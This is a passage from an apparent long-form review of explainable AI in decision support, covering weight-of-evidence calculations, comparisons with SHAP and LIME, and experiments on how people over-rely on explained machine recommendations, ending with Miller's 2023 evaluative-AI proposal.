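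The courtroom's safeguards are harder to copy in a decision aid. The prosecution and defence each put forward an account, so someone argues for every proposition under comparison. A doctor working alone chooses both hypotheses herself, and nobody argues for the ones she leaves out or cross-examines the aid. In T's case a second expert could check each ratio, but a doctor with a few minutes per patient has to take the figures largely on trust. Gittelson and colleagues answered Lund and Iyer by pointing to explanation, questioning and the jury's freedom to disagree. Only the freedom to disagree is sure to remain with a decision aid, so its designers would have to show the range of plausible ratios.

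The reason for withholding the answer is also weaker outside the court. A forensic scientist examines one kind of trace and has not heard the rest of the case, so she has no sound basis for a probability of guilt. A program that reads the whole patient record may have both the findings and the local frequency of each disease, and could calculate the probability of an embolism better than the doctor can. The law also reserves the verdict for the court, whoever would judge best. A designer who withholds the program's answer from a doctor has no such rule to rely on, and needs evidence that the doctor decides better without it.

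## Splitting a machine prediction into evidence for and against, 1997–2021

The scientist in the burglary case could explain her ratio of 1,900 because she had multiplied the figures herself. A classifier, a program that learns from past examples how to sort new cases into classes, usually outputs only a probability for each class. Anyone who wants to turn that output into a table of findings for and against must first decide how much each feature, or item of input, contributed. Researchers have found several ways to do this, and the same feature can count for a class under one method and against it under another.

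### Balance sheets for other kinds of model

Spiegelhalter and Knill-Jones could print their balance sheet for ulcers directly because their model was a sum of weights. In a belief network, which is a diagram of linked conditions with probabilities attached, a finding may bear on a diagnosis only through an intermediate condition. Suppose swelling in one leg occurs in 80% of patients with a clot in that leg and 8% of those without, and that half of patients with an embolism have a leg clot, compared with 5% of other patients. Swelling then occurs in 44% of patients with an embolism and 11.6% of the rest, so it gives 10 decibans of evidence for a leg clot but only 5.8 for an embolism.

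In *Graphical Explanation in Belief Networks*, Almond, Madigan and Mosurski (1997) drew such weights along the links of the network, so that a viewer could see where the evidence weakened. Their method worked only when there was a single path between each finding and the diagnosis. *An evaluation of explanations of probabilistic inference* describes INSITE, a program for belief networks that measured a finding's influence by removing that finding and recalculating.

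In 2006 Brett Poulin and colleagues published ExplainD, which displayed the positive and negative evidence behind each decision made by classifiers that add up evidence, including naive Bayes and logistic regression. Szafron, Greiner and colleagues, from the same University of Alberta group, noted in *Explaining Naïve Bayes Classifications* that users may hesitate to trust a predicted label when the training data contain errors. ExplainD handled choices between two classes, and Le, Miller and colleagues remark in *Towards the New XAI* (2024) that it still needed to be evaluated in experiments.

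Robnik-Sikonja and Kononenko (2008), in *Explaining Classifications For Individual Instances*, extended the idea to any classifier. They compared the prediction for a case with the prediction when one feature is unknown, which they approximated by averaging predictions over the feature's possible values. One of their measures was the change in the log odds, which is a weight of evidence.

Removing one feature at a time fails when either of two features is enough to produce the prediction. Suppose an alarm sounds if either of two blood markers is high, and both are. The alarm would still sound if one marker were removed, so each gets a contribution of zero. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, addressed this with a rule for dividing winnings among the members of a team. The rule averages a feature's effect over every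 order in which the features could be added, so the two markers share the credit equally. Because the number of combinations doubles with each feature, they estimated the average from a sample.

### A newspaper article with two telling words

In *Weight of Evidence as a Basis for Human-Oriented Explanations*, Alvarez-Melis, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2019) returned to Good's measure and tried it on two simple applications. In *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability*, Alvarez-Melis, Kaur and colleagues (2021) extended it to many features and classes. They started from research on how people explain things, including Tim Miller's survey of over 250 papers. People usually explain why one thing happened instead of another. For example, a doctor might say that a fever fits flu better than a cold. A feature's weight makes the same kind of comparison, because it is the logarithm of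 a likelihood ratio, which compares how likely the feature is under each of two classes.

A hypothetical classifier sorts news articles into three equally common channels. It uses naive Bayes, which treats the features as conditionally independent. One article contains the words "minister" and "shares".

| Share of articles containing | World | Business | Technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| "minister" | 40% | 20% | 5% |
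| "shares" | 5% | 40% | 20% |
| Both words | 2% | 8% | 1% |

The classifier gives business a probability of 8/11, or 73%. In decibans, the evidence for business is:

| | Against world | Against technology |
|---|---|---|
| "minister" | −3.0 | +6.0 |
| "shares" | +9.0 | +3.0 |
| **Total** | **+6.0** | **+9.0** |

Both totals match the first table exactly, since a ratio of 4 (6.0 decibans) is 8% to 2% and a ratio of 8 (9.0 decibans) is 8% to 1%. "Minister" belongs in the "against" column if the alternative is world and in the "for" column if the alternative is technology.

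### The error in adding weights against "all other classes"

A display that gives business a single list of evidence must compare it with a single alternative, and the obvious choice is all the other channels combined. "Minister" occurs in 20% of business articles and 22.5% of the others, for a weight of −0.5. "Shares" occurs in 40% of business articles and 12.5% of the others, for a weight of +5.1. The weights sum to about +4.5, which raises the probability of business from 33% to 59%, but the correct figure is 73%. If the program does the same for the other two channels, the three probabilities add up to 87% instead of 100%.

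The cause is that the alternative to business is a mixture of channels, the case Good warned about. It is not double counting, because the words are independent within each channel. After "shares" is seen, technology is four times as likely as world. Only 12% of non-business articles that contain "shares" also contain "minister", so "minister" now supports business by 2.2 decibans. Adding that to 5.1 gives the correct total of 7.3.

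Le and colleagues add single-feature weights in this way for houses in three price classes: low, medium and high. The sum is especially likely to mislead for the medium class. Suppose 10% of low-priced houses, 50% of medium ones and 90% of high-priced ones are well built, and that 90%, 50% and 10%, respectively, are old. For a well-built old house, each feature has a weight of zero for "medium", so the display would show no evidence either way, even though the two features together raise the probability of "medium" from 33% to 58%.

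When the classes are equally common, Le and colleagues also propose taking the class with the highest total as the model's prediction. With three classes, this can pick the wrong one. Suppose one word occurs in 45% of world articles, 10% of business articles and 1% of technology articles, and another word occurs in 4%, 19% and 4%. An article with both words is slightly more likely to be business, but world has the higher total, +4.5 compared with +3.1. With only two classes, this error cannot occur, because "all other classes" is then a single class.

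### Adding features in order

The chain rule of probability gives a sum that is always exact:

total weight = weight of feature 1 + weight of feature 2 given feature 1 + weight of feature 3 given features 1 and 2 + …

Each step uses only cases that have the earlier features, which corrects for a changing mixture as well as for overlap. But the individual weights depend on the order. With "shares" first, "minister" scores +2.2. With "minister" first, it scores −0.5 and "shares" scores +7.8. The total is 7.3 either way, but "minister" moves from evidence for to evidence against. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues recommend an order that fits the known dependencies between features or, failing that, a random order or one sorted by weight.

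The rule works equally well if each step adds a group of features. A doctor cannot read a thousand weights, but she could read one for breathing, one for temperature and one for blood tests. Grouping can also combine overlapping features into a single entry, if the model estimates their joint probability.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues applied the same principle to hypotheses. Either side of a comparison can be a set of classes, so a program can first compare viral with bacterial diseases, and then flu with the other viral diseases. Their algorithm repeatedly splits the remaining classes and keeps the part that contains the model's prediction. It favors splits that the evidence strongly supports and that divide the classes evenly. In one example from their user study, a model predicted with 75% probability that an article came from the business channel, and the tool explained this in three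 steps. The weights below are in decibans.

| In favour of | Against | Prior | Evidence | Result | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business, social media, world | Entertainment, lifestyle, technology | 0.1 | 8.5 | 8.6 | 7.3 to 1 |
| Business, social media | World | 0.1 | 16.2 | 16.3 | 43 to 1 |
| Business | Social media | 4.3 | 4.0 | 8.3 | 6.8 to 1 |

The odds correspond to probabilities of 88%, 98% and 87%, which multiply to the model's 75%. The last step relies on the prior as much as on the evidence, because the data contained far fewer social media articles than business ones. A single list of reasons for "business" would not have shown this.

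Weights of evidence can compare any two sets of classes, including two to which the model assigns low probability. But the algorithm always ends at the model's answer, so the 2021 tool was a form of recommendation-driven support.

Its tutorial also grouped the weights into verbal classes, with the boundaries that Kass and Raftery had used. Le and colleagues list the resulting seven labels:

| Label | Decibans | Likelihood ratio |
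|---|---|---|
| Decisive against | Below −20 | Below 1/100 |
| Strong against | −20 to −10 | 1/100 to 1/10 |
| Substantial against | −10 to −5 | 1/10 to about 1/3 |
| Not significant | −5 to 5 | About 1/3 to 3 |
| Substantial in favour | 5 to 10 | About 3 to 10 |
| Strong in favour | 10 to 20 | 10 to 100 |
| Decisive in favour | Above 20 | Above 100 |

On this scale "minister" is "not significant" for business when the alternative is all other channels. Against technology alone, it is "substantial in favour".

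### What SHAP and LIME measure

Most designers who explain a classifier use one of two other methods, LIME or SHAP. LIME, which Marco Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2016, runs the classifier on altered copies of the case and fits a simple model, usually a weighted sum, to the results. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, uses the same game-theory rule as Štrumbelj and Kononenko.

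| Method | What a feature's number measures | What it is compared against |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of evidence | How much more probable the feature is under one hypothesis than under another | A stated alternative |
| SHAP | The feature's share of the gap between this prediction and the average prediction | The model's average output |
| LIME | The feature's effect in a simple model that imitates the classifier near this case | Altered copies of the case |

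One version of SHAP treats a missing word as unknown. For the article above, the probability of business starts at 33%. Adding "shares" first raises it to 62%, and adding "minister" then raises it to 73%. Adding "minister" first lowers it to 31%, and adding "shares" then raises it to 73%. Averaging the two orders gives +35 percentage points for "shares" and +4 for "minister". An editor deciding between business and world would see "minister" as slight support for business, although the word halves the odds of business against world. A designer could instead apply SHAP to the odds between those two channels, but would have to choose that comparison deliberately.

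The methods also treat prior probabilities differently. Suppose a program gives worsening heart failure a probability of 78% in a clinic where 90% of breathless patients have it. SHAP and LIME both explain the 78%. In decibans, the prior is 9.5 and the program's 78% is 5.5, so this patient's findings are 4.0 decibans of evidence against heart failure. A doctor who sees only "78%" might well assume that the findings support the diagnosis.

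For some simple models the differences disappear. In logistic regression, the log odds are a weighted sum of the features. If the features are conditionally independent, each term is that feature's weight of evidence, and Alvarez-Melis and colleagues show that LIME recovers the same terms under suitable settings. They also tested stability by measuring how much explanations changed after small changes to the input. On all but one of their benchmark datasets, weights of evidence were on average at least as close to ideal stability as LIME and SHAP, though stable weights can still be incorrect or unhelpful.

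### The probability of the input

For any classifier that outputs probabilities, the total weight of evidence is the final log odds minus the prior log odds. Dividing that total among the features is harder, because it requires the probability of each feature under each class. Naive Bayes stores those probabilities, but most modern classifiers learn only the probability of each class given the input, which is enough to choose an answer.

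Alvarez-Melis and colleagues therefore fitted a second model to estimate how probable the inputs are under each class. They grouped the training cases by the classifier's predictions rather than their true labels, so that the weights would describe the classifier's behaviour, including its mistakes. The second model adds its own errors. If it misestimates how often world articles mention ministers, the evidence shown will be wrong even though the classifier's prediction has not changed.

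Counting works for single words but not for images. A picture of only 10 by 10 black or white pixels can take more than 10³⁰ forms, so almost none will occur twice. Treating the pixels as independent avoids this problem but overstates the evidence, since neighbouring pixels tend to match. If 1,000 pixels in one dark patch each favoured a diagnosis by a ratio of 1.1, their weights would add up to 414 decibans. Text also violates the independence assumption, because the probability of a word depends on the words before it. Scoring each word separately would count "clot" as evidence for an embolism in the sentence "no sign of a clot".

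For text, Alvarez-Melis and colleagues suggested neural networks that predict each item from the ones before it. For images, they suggested other models that estimate probabilities directly, but accepted that the method was of limited use there. Some later systems avoided this problem by scoring recognisable concepts in an image instead of pixels.

They tested the estimates on a classifier whose weights they could calculate exactly, comparing those weights with estimates made from samples of its output. The estimates improved with more samples and worsened gradually as the number of features grew. But the classifier and the model used to estimate its weights were both naive Bayes, so, as they pointed out, the test could not show how much error the independence assumption causes when it is false.

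### Ten practitioners try the tool

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues then tested their tool on people who build machine learning models for a living. They chose 10 participants at random from 41 people who answered a survey, and those 10 had between 1 and 20 years' experience. On a scale from 0 to 7, the participants on average rated their familiarity with log odds at 3.2 and with weight of evidence at 0.9. Each took a tutorial of about 40 minutes, then used the tool while thinking aloud. Sessions took 1.7 hours on average.

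The participants explained the predictions of a model that sorted news articles into six channels and classified 83% of the test articles correctly. In one part of the study, they could choose between weights for single features and weights for groups of features, and answered questions such as which aspects of the article contributed most. In another part, explanations came in one step or several, and participants answered questions about why the model had rejected certain channels. The researchers marked the answers against a key that two of them had prepared.

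Seven of the ten participants struggled with prior probabilities. They spent a third of their tutorial time on the topic, and most ended up ignoring the priors or using them incorrectly. But participants correctly answered later questions for which the priors mattered, perhaps because the tool displayed the class probabilities. These participants worked with probabilities professionally, so doctors may also struggle if they have to supply the priors themselves.

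Some participants also confused a negative weight with a negative value of the feature, and two gave wrong answers as a result. The tutorial may have added to the confusion, because it gave the logarithm of 2 as 0.30, the base-10 value, while its table of strengths used natural logarithms, which give 0.69.

The stepwise explanations worked better. Seven of the ten participants answered the questions about rejected channels accurately, and one called the sequence a "story of how the prediction was made." Participants had no clear preference between single features and feature groups and often switched between them. They most often asked for a more interactive tool that would let them switch without rerunning the code. Those who spent longer on the tutorial tended to give better answers, though they may simply have been more careful.

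The study had ten participants and no comparison group, so it cannot show that weights of evidence are easier to understand than LIME or SHAP. It tested how well participants understood a model's answer that they could see. They never had to choose a channel themselves, so the results do not show whether the weights would have improved their choices.

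## Explained recommendations, over-reliance, and asking users to answer first, 2019 onwards

The practitioners who tried Alvarez-Melis and colleagues' tool could mostly work out why a model had chosen its answer. A doctor needs explanations to help with a harder task, noticing when the answer is wrong. Developers of explained recommendations hoped that a bad answer would come with a bad-looking explanation, so people would notice the mistake. Researchers tested this in dozens of experiments and found that explanations mostly didn't help in this way. Some of them then asked people to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's.

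### When the machine is no better than the person

Many early experiments seemed to favour explanations, because people who received an explained recommendation did better than people working alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noted in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the programs in these studies were much more accurate than the people and would have done better still on their own. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, people with the program 75%, and the program alone 87%. When the program is that much more accurate, anything that persuades people to follow its recommendations will raise their scores, whether or not they have understood the explanation.

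Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test questions on which the machine was about as accurate as people. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks. In two, workers judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive or negative, and the machine was right on 84% of the 50 reviews in each set. In the third, workers answered 20 logic questions from a law school admission test, and the machine was right on 65%. Workers earned bonuses for accuracy, but on the review tasks, copying the machine was not accurate enough to earn the larger bonuses.

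Some workers had no help. Others saw the machine's recommendation with its confidence as a percentage, and some of them also saw an explanation of either the recommended answer or the machine's top two answers. Another version explained the second answer only when the machine was unsure. For reviews, the explanation was a set of highlighted words or sentences, and for the logic questions it was a short written argument.

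On the beer reviews, workers alone were right 82% of the time. With the machine's recommendation and confidence percentage, they were right 89% of the time, better than either the workers or the machine alone. Adding an explanation gave 88%. No explanation produced a significant improvement over the confidence percentage on any of the three tasks, even when a person, not the machine, had chosen the highlighted passages. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer tended to make people more accurate when the machine was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

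The explanations may have added little because low confidence percentages already showed workers which reviews to check more carefully. In each set of reviews, seven of the machine's eight errors were in the half on which it was less confident.

The version that explained the top two answers comes closest to showing evidence for competing hypotheses. In a pilot study, people who saw both explanations were less likely to follow the machine's mistakes than people who saw one, but they benefited less when it was right. In the main study, seeing both explanations made no difference to accuracy, and people who saw both were the least likely to call the explanations useful. Because the machine's choice was still on the screen, these results do not show how people would use evidence on both sides without a recommendation.

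### The average over 106 experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported the performance of people alone, the machine alone and the two together. To combine studies that measured different things, they used Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores. A value of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium.

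| People with a machine, compared with | Hedges' *g* |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| The better of people alone and the machine alone | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, in tasks of choosing an answer | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, where the people were better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, where the machine was better | −0.54 |

People usually did better with a machine's help, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The last two rows show how much the result depended on whether the person or the machine was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues give an example in which the same researchers tested two tasks with the same interface and a machine that was 73% accurate on both. When judging fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with help, still below the machine. When classifying photographs of birds, they were right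 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves.

Neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to the pooled results. The finding about confidence is in tension with Bansal and colleagues' experiment, in which workers with the machine's help outperformed the machine alone, though that study did not test recommendations without a confidence score. The effects also varied greatly between studies, and the pooled comparison covers only whether an explanation was given, so it could miss the benefit of one useful kind of explanation if several other kinds were useless.

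In more than 95% of the combinations, the machine gave its input and the person made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues thought that people and machines might do better if each took the part of the task it did best. Only three of the experiments divided the work in advance, and their average result (+0.22) was too uncertain to establish a benefit. Hypothesis-driven support also divides the work, with the machine assembling the evidence and the person choosing between the hypotheses.

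### Explanations that make an answer checkable

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argued that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommended answer, and that this is why a few kinds of explanation succeed where most fail. They thought it mattered little how faithfully an explanation describes the machine's reasoning.

Their main example is a program that answers yes or no to whether any route leads from a maze's entrance to its exit. Without an explanation, the user must trust the program or solve the maze herself. If the program draws a route, she can follow it and see whether it passes through a wall. She then needs to solve only the mazes for which the drawn route fails. She can gain even from a program that is less accurate than she is, because checking its routes is much quicker than finding her own. A valid route proves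 that the maze can be solved, but when the drawn route fails, another may still exist.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 results from earlier studies by whether the explanation let people check the AI's recommendation. In the five where it did, people and the AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in only three of the other 24, and in those three people did just as well with only a recommendation and a confidence score. The pattern fits the theory perhaps too neatly, since Fok and Weld classified the results themselves after they had appeared, and put written rationales in both groups, depending on the task.

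Most explanations of medical predictions don't allow such a check. If a program recommends a diagnosis of embolism and points to the recent operation and the fast heart rate, the doctor can confirm both facts in the record and still not know whether the man has a clot. Splitting the evidence into two columns gives her separate claims to check, but it doesn't solve that problem. She can look up the date of the operation in seconds, but she has no quick way to confirm how much more common recent operations are in patients with an embolism than in those without one.

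Explanations are more promising for factual questions. Fok and Weld note that a passage from a trusted source can let a reader verify the answer to such a question, but highlighting the words that most influenced a model does not help the reader judge whether the model's answer is right.

### Ways of getting the person's judgement first

Another possible reason for the disappointing results is that people do not read explanations closely enough to catch a mistake. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argued that weighing every explanation takes effort, so people decide whether to follow the machine based on a general impression of its competence. If so, better explanations will not help much, because any explanation makes the machine look competent.

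They borrowed a remedy from medicine, where doctors use checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" to interrupt snap judgements. These are forms of cognitive forcing, which adds a step at the moment of decision to make people think. Buçinca and colleagues tested the first three designs below, and Gajos tested the last one the following year with another colleague.

| Design | What the person does | When the machine's answer appears |
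|---|---|---|
| Answer, then update | Gives an answer without help | Afterwards, with a chance to change the first answer |
| Advice on request | Works on the question and may press a button for help | Only if she asks |
| Forced wait | Looks at the question for 30 seconds | After the wait |
| Explanation-only display | Reads the machine's evidence and works out the answer | Never |

The 199 people in Buçinca and colleagues' analysis were asked to make meals healthier. For each photograph of a meal, they picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and then a replacement with a similar flavour. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its errors. On a quarter of the questions, it missed the main source of carbohydrate, such as rice, and recommended replacing something else. Its explanation listed the flavour and carbohydrate content of the suggested replacements. Participants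 could have caught the error by looking at the photograph.

| Result for picking the ingredient to replace | No machine | Explained recommendation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, over all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right, when the machine was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the machine, when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, but much of it remained. On the questions the machine got wrong, people working without it were right 49% of the time, far more often than people who had to think before using it. Since a quarter of the recommendations were wrong, a gain of 19 points on those questions should have raised the overall score by nearly five points, but the score rose by only one. People must therefore have lost roughly as much by rejecting or missing correct recommendations. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly.

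Participants did not much like the forcing designs, even though these helped them, and found them more complex than the simple explained recommendation. Those who trusted a design more, or said they would like to use it often, tended to do worse when the machine was wrong.

Buçinca and colleagues also asked participants how much they enjoyed demanding mental work. When the machine was wrong, people who enjoyed it got both the ingredient and its replacement right 11% of the time with cognitive forcing and 2% without. For the others, cognitive forcing raised the rate from 3% to 6%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers worried that such designs would widen the gap between the two groups, but both groups improved by a similar amount on the easier step of spotting the right ingredient, so the evidence for a widening gap is mixed.

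### Hiding the answer and keeping the explanation

Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, looked at what people remembered, reasoning that people learn from an explanation if they think about it but not if they merely follow the recommendation. Similarly, in earlier research on navigation, people whose map showed their position but no turn arrows found their way just as well as people with arrows, and learned more about where they had been.

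Participants saw pairs of meals and chose the one with more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each question depended on one fact, for instance that avocados are a significant source of fat. Participants answered three questions on each fact, the first without help, the second with one of the designs, and the third without help again, to measure what they had learned.

In the first experiment, 251 people saw a recommendation and an explanation together. They made better choices at the time but learned no more than people who were only told whether they were right. In the second, 268 people answered first and then saw the recommendation and explanation. They also made better decisions without learning, contrary to what Gajos and Mamykina had expected. Showing an explanation without a recommendation was the only design that improved both decisions and learning, in an experiment with 221 people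 and in a repeat with 300.

Tim Miller used these results as part of the evidence for his 2023 proposal to withhold the recommendation, but they support it only in part. The simulated machine was always right, so nobody could over-rely on it, and the experiments could not show whether people would reject a bad explanation. The explanations also argued for the correct meal, so a participant who read that avocados are full of fat, and saw an avocado on only one of the plates, could easily infer the answer. Weighing evidence for and against several hypotheses takes far more work, and users might do it badly.

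The failure of asking users to answer first is more surprising, because answering first seems to require a lot of thought. Perhaps people thought about their own answer, then accepted or dismissed the machine's answer without considering it.

### Radiologists who rarely changed their minds

Most of these experiments used online workers on everyday tasks. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, instead studied 19 veterinary radiologists employed by Mars, a pet healthcare company. Each examined 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 abnormalities were present. Eleven saw the AI's output along with each X-ray. The other eight gave a provisional answer first, then saw the output and could revise their answer.

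The program displayed a probability for every abnormality and a red triangle beside any that reached 60%. Radiologists who saw the output immediately reported 48% of the abnormalities that the program rated between 60% and 65%, but only 20% of those between 55% and 59%. Those who answered first reported 40% and 25%. The small difference in probability can hardly explain the jump from 20% to 48%, so the triangle probably caused much of it.

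This influence was weaker for abnormalities that needed urgent care. Radiologists who saw the program's results first reported 67% of the urgent abnormalities it flagged, compared with 65% for those who made their own assessment first. For less serious findings, the figures were 76% and 65%. The radiologists seem to have relied on their own judgment when a mistake would be dangerous, and relied more on the program otherwise.

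Overall accuracy was 91% when the program went first and 90% when the radiologists did, which reveals very little. Only 91 of the 1,320 possible abnormalities were present according to the benchmark, so someone who marked every one absent would have been 93% accurate. A more useful comparison covers the abnormalities that radiologists usually agree about:

| Accuracy on abnormalities with little dispute | Program first | Radiologist first |
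|---|---|---|
| Program right | 96% | 94% |
| Program wrong | 62% | 66% |

When the radiologists answered first, the program's errors misled them slightly less, but they also benefited slightly less from its help. With so few participants, neither difference is reliable.

The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 provisional answers, about 5% of those that conflicted with the program. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people avoid the effort of reopening a finished analysis. But only 52% of the abnormalities the program flagged were present according to the benchmark, so a radiologist who ignored a flag was often right.

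Answering first did not noticeably slow the work, but the radiologists rated the program's help as useful on 17% of images when they had answered first and on 36% when they had not, though in groups this small the difference could be chance. Participants complained of searching for abnormalities that they eventually decided were absent, and one said of false flags that "it's an extra step to 'ignore' it". Some found that the tool interrupted their usual way of working.

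Radiologists who saw the program's output from the start were also more likely to want a second opinion when they disagreed with it. When they saw an abnormality that the program had not flagged, they would have consulted a colleague 11% of the time, compared with 6% for those who answered first. Radiologists who had already committed to an answer seem to have treated disagreement as less of a warning.

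### Language models that explain a diagnosis

Language models made it easy to add a fluent written explanation to any recommendation. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026), Xu, Hu and colleagues tested how explanations affected 623 members of the public and 153 primary care physicians. They compared a plain prediction and confidence score with three kinds of explanation: a heat map over the image, similar images with the same diagnosis, and a paragraph written by the language model GPT-4V.

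Members of the public judged whether each of 12 photographs showed melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. The machine was right on 10 of them. Accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with help, but always following the machine would have given 83%. The table shows how many percentage points each format added or removed.

| What the public saw | Machine right | Machine wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
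| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Language-model paragraph | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The language model's paragraph helped people most when the machine was right and hurt them most when it was wrong. It came out ahead overall because the machine was right five times out of six. If the effects stayed the same, its advantage over a plain prediction would vanish once the machine's accuracy dropped to about 58%, and at that point both would make people less accurate than they were alone. A persuasive explanation is useful when the machine is right, but users cannot tell whether it is right from how persuasive the explanation is.

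The physicians had the much harder task of naming the disease in each photograph from 34 possible conditions, and without help they were right only 11.5% of the time. The machine's advice raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points. Its wrong predictions barely reduced their accuracy, which Xu and colleagues attribute to their medical knowledge. Of the four formats, the language-model paragraphs helped the physicians least, though the differences were not significant. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports Xu's explanation that clinicians have already formed their own diagnosis and judge the machine's answer by what they learned in training.

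That explanation may be right, but the low starting point could also explain the result, because people who are usually wrong without help have few correct answers for bad advice to spoil. A group of 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the machine more than the physicians did, which supports Xu and colleagues' account. But that comparison doesn't show how well experienced doctors resist bad advice on cases they would normally get right.

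Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 lay people to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively, with labels from GPT-4 that were right 80% of the time. The tutors did no better than the lay people when working alone, and did worse than them with the labels because they overrode more of the correct ones. Written explanations increased over-reliance, reduced under-reliance and did not change accuracy. The typical judgement took six or seven seconds with a bare label and ten to twelve with an explanation.

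Chen and colleagues' figures also show why over-reliance is easy to exaggerate. They counted every wrong answer that matched the machine's wrong label as over-reliance. People who saw labels gave such answers on 65% to 84% of the machine's mistakes, depending on the group and the display. But people who saw no labels made the same mistakes slightly more than half the time, so the labels can account for only the difference.

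### What changed when the machine went first

Xu and colleagues also randomly varied the order. Some participants gave a diagnosis and then saw the machine's answer with its explanation. The others saw the answer and explanation first, gave a diagnosis, and then reconsidered it with the machine's output hidden. By the end, everyone had made two decisions with the same information, and final accuracy did not differ between the two orders for either the public or the physicians.

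The order did seem to affect who deferred. The researchers labelled a participant "deferential" if she was correct only on images the machine had also got right. Showing the machine's answer first increased the share of deferential people among the public by 8.4 percentage points on average, though this could be chance. Among physicians, the biggest increase was 19 points, with the language model's paragraphs. Physicians were thus more open to those paragraphs before making their own diagnosis than afterward, when they seemed to resist them.

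The label is crude. Each member of the public saw only two images that the machine got wrong, and someone guessing at random would get both wrong a quarter of the time. A physician who is right on 11.5% of images would get two out of two wrong about 78% of the time, even without the machine's advice. Comparing the two orders is still informative because the same problem affects both, but the label cannot be used to count how many people really deferred.

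Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the machine's. Zewe also reports a suggestion that the machine should then point out other conditions to consider instead of explaining its own diagnosis in more detail. No group in the experiment used that design.

### Leaning on the machine or on one's own first answer

People who see the machine's answer first lean towards it, even when it is wrong, while people who answer first may cling to their own answer. To illustrate this trade-off, suppose again that a program is right in 85 cases out of 100 and the doctor in 75. Both are right in 65 cases, only the doctor in 10, only the program in 20, and neither in 5.

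- If the program goes first and she always follows it, she is right in 85 cases.
- If she goes first and never changes her mind, she is right in 75.
- If she goes first and switches to the program's answer in a random 5% of the cases where exactly one of them is right, the rate at which Fogliato's radiologists revised theirs, she is right in 75.5.

To beat the program, she must choose the right answer in more than 20 of the 30 cases in which only one of them is right. Answering first gives her an independent opinion to compare with the program's, so she can look again at the cases where they disagree. But it does not teach her how to judge who is more likely to be right about a particular patient.

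A doctor who must commit to a diagnosis first also misses the kind of early list that helped the British general practitioners, unless the program suggests questions or conditions without choosing between them. Advice on request, as in the stand-alone diagnostic programs, doesn't help a doctor who feels too sure to ask for it.

Even without a recommendation, the order in which people see information can still influence them. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people how they felt about four products, such as a camera and a dog leash. People answered after reading the product description, again after reading either an AI summary of customer reviews or the reviews themselves, and again after reading both. The summary swayed people more when it came first. The reviews had a similar influence in either position and could shift an opinion formed from the summary,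 but a summary that came second could not shift an opinion formed from the reviews.

Participants rated the reviews as more helpful than the summaries, even when the summary had changed their opinion more. There was no correct opinion of the dog leash, so the experiment measured influence rather than error. The experiment still matters for a screen that lists evidence without a verdict, because the designer has to choose which hypothesis and which column the doctor will read first.

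## Miller's 2023 proposal for evaluative AI

By 2023 researchers had tried explaining the machine's answer, delaying it and, in a few experiments, hiding it. Miller argued that all these aids had the same fault, because they gave reasons only for the machine's answer. He based his argument on psychological research into how people make decisions and ran no experiment. He declared explainable AI dead in his title, but he meant only the practice of attaching a justification to a recommendation. He expected existing methods, such as weights of evidence, to remain useful for producing evidence.

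### Bluster and Prudence

Miller asks the reader to imagine two friends with excellent records on difficult decisions. Bluster always tells you the right decision, even when unsure, and then gives reasons. Prudence asks what you propose and gives you the evidence for and against it. Prudence does the same for any alternative you raise, but never gives you an answer. When Miller surveyed the audience at one of his talks, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

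Someone who disagrees with Bluster gets little further help. Sporsem and colleagues call Bluster's style "recommend and defend". A program that recommends treating the breathless man for heart failure can explain why it rejected embolism, but it doesn't give the reasons for suspecting one. The program also determines which condition the doctor gets feedback on.

The show of hands is weak evidence, because the audience chose between two friends without having to do the extra work that Prudence's method requires. They were also not offered a third friend, who would go through the evidence on your plan and then tell you her own opinion and how sure she was of it.

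### Six criteria for a good aid

Miller took his criteria from ten "cardinal decision issues" that Frank Yates and Georges Potworowski had listed. He used the issues most relevant to explained decision support, and added that people should understand the aid itself. A good aid, on his account, helps people with:

- **Options:** finding them, and narrowing them down to the realistic ones.
- **Possibilities:** seeing what could follow from each option.
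- **Judgement:** judging which outcomes are most likely.
- **Value:** seeing how each option would help or harm the people it affects.
- **Trade-offs:** comparing the options on all these points.
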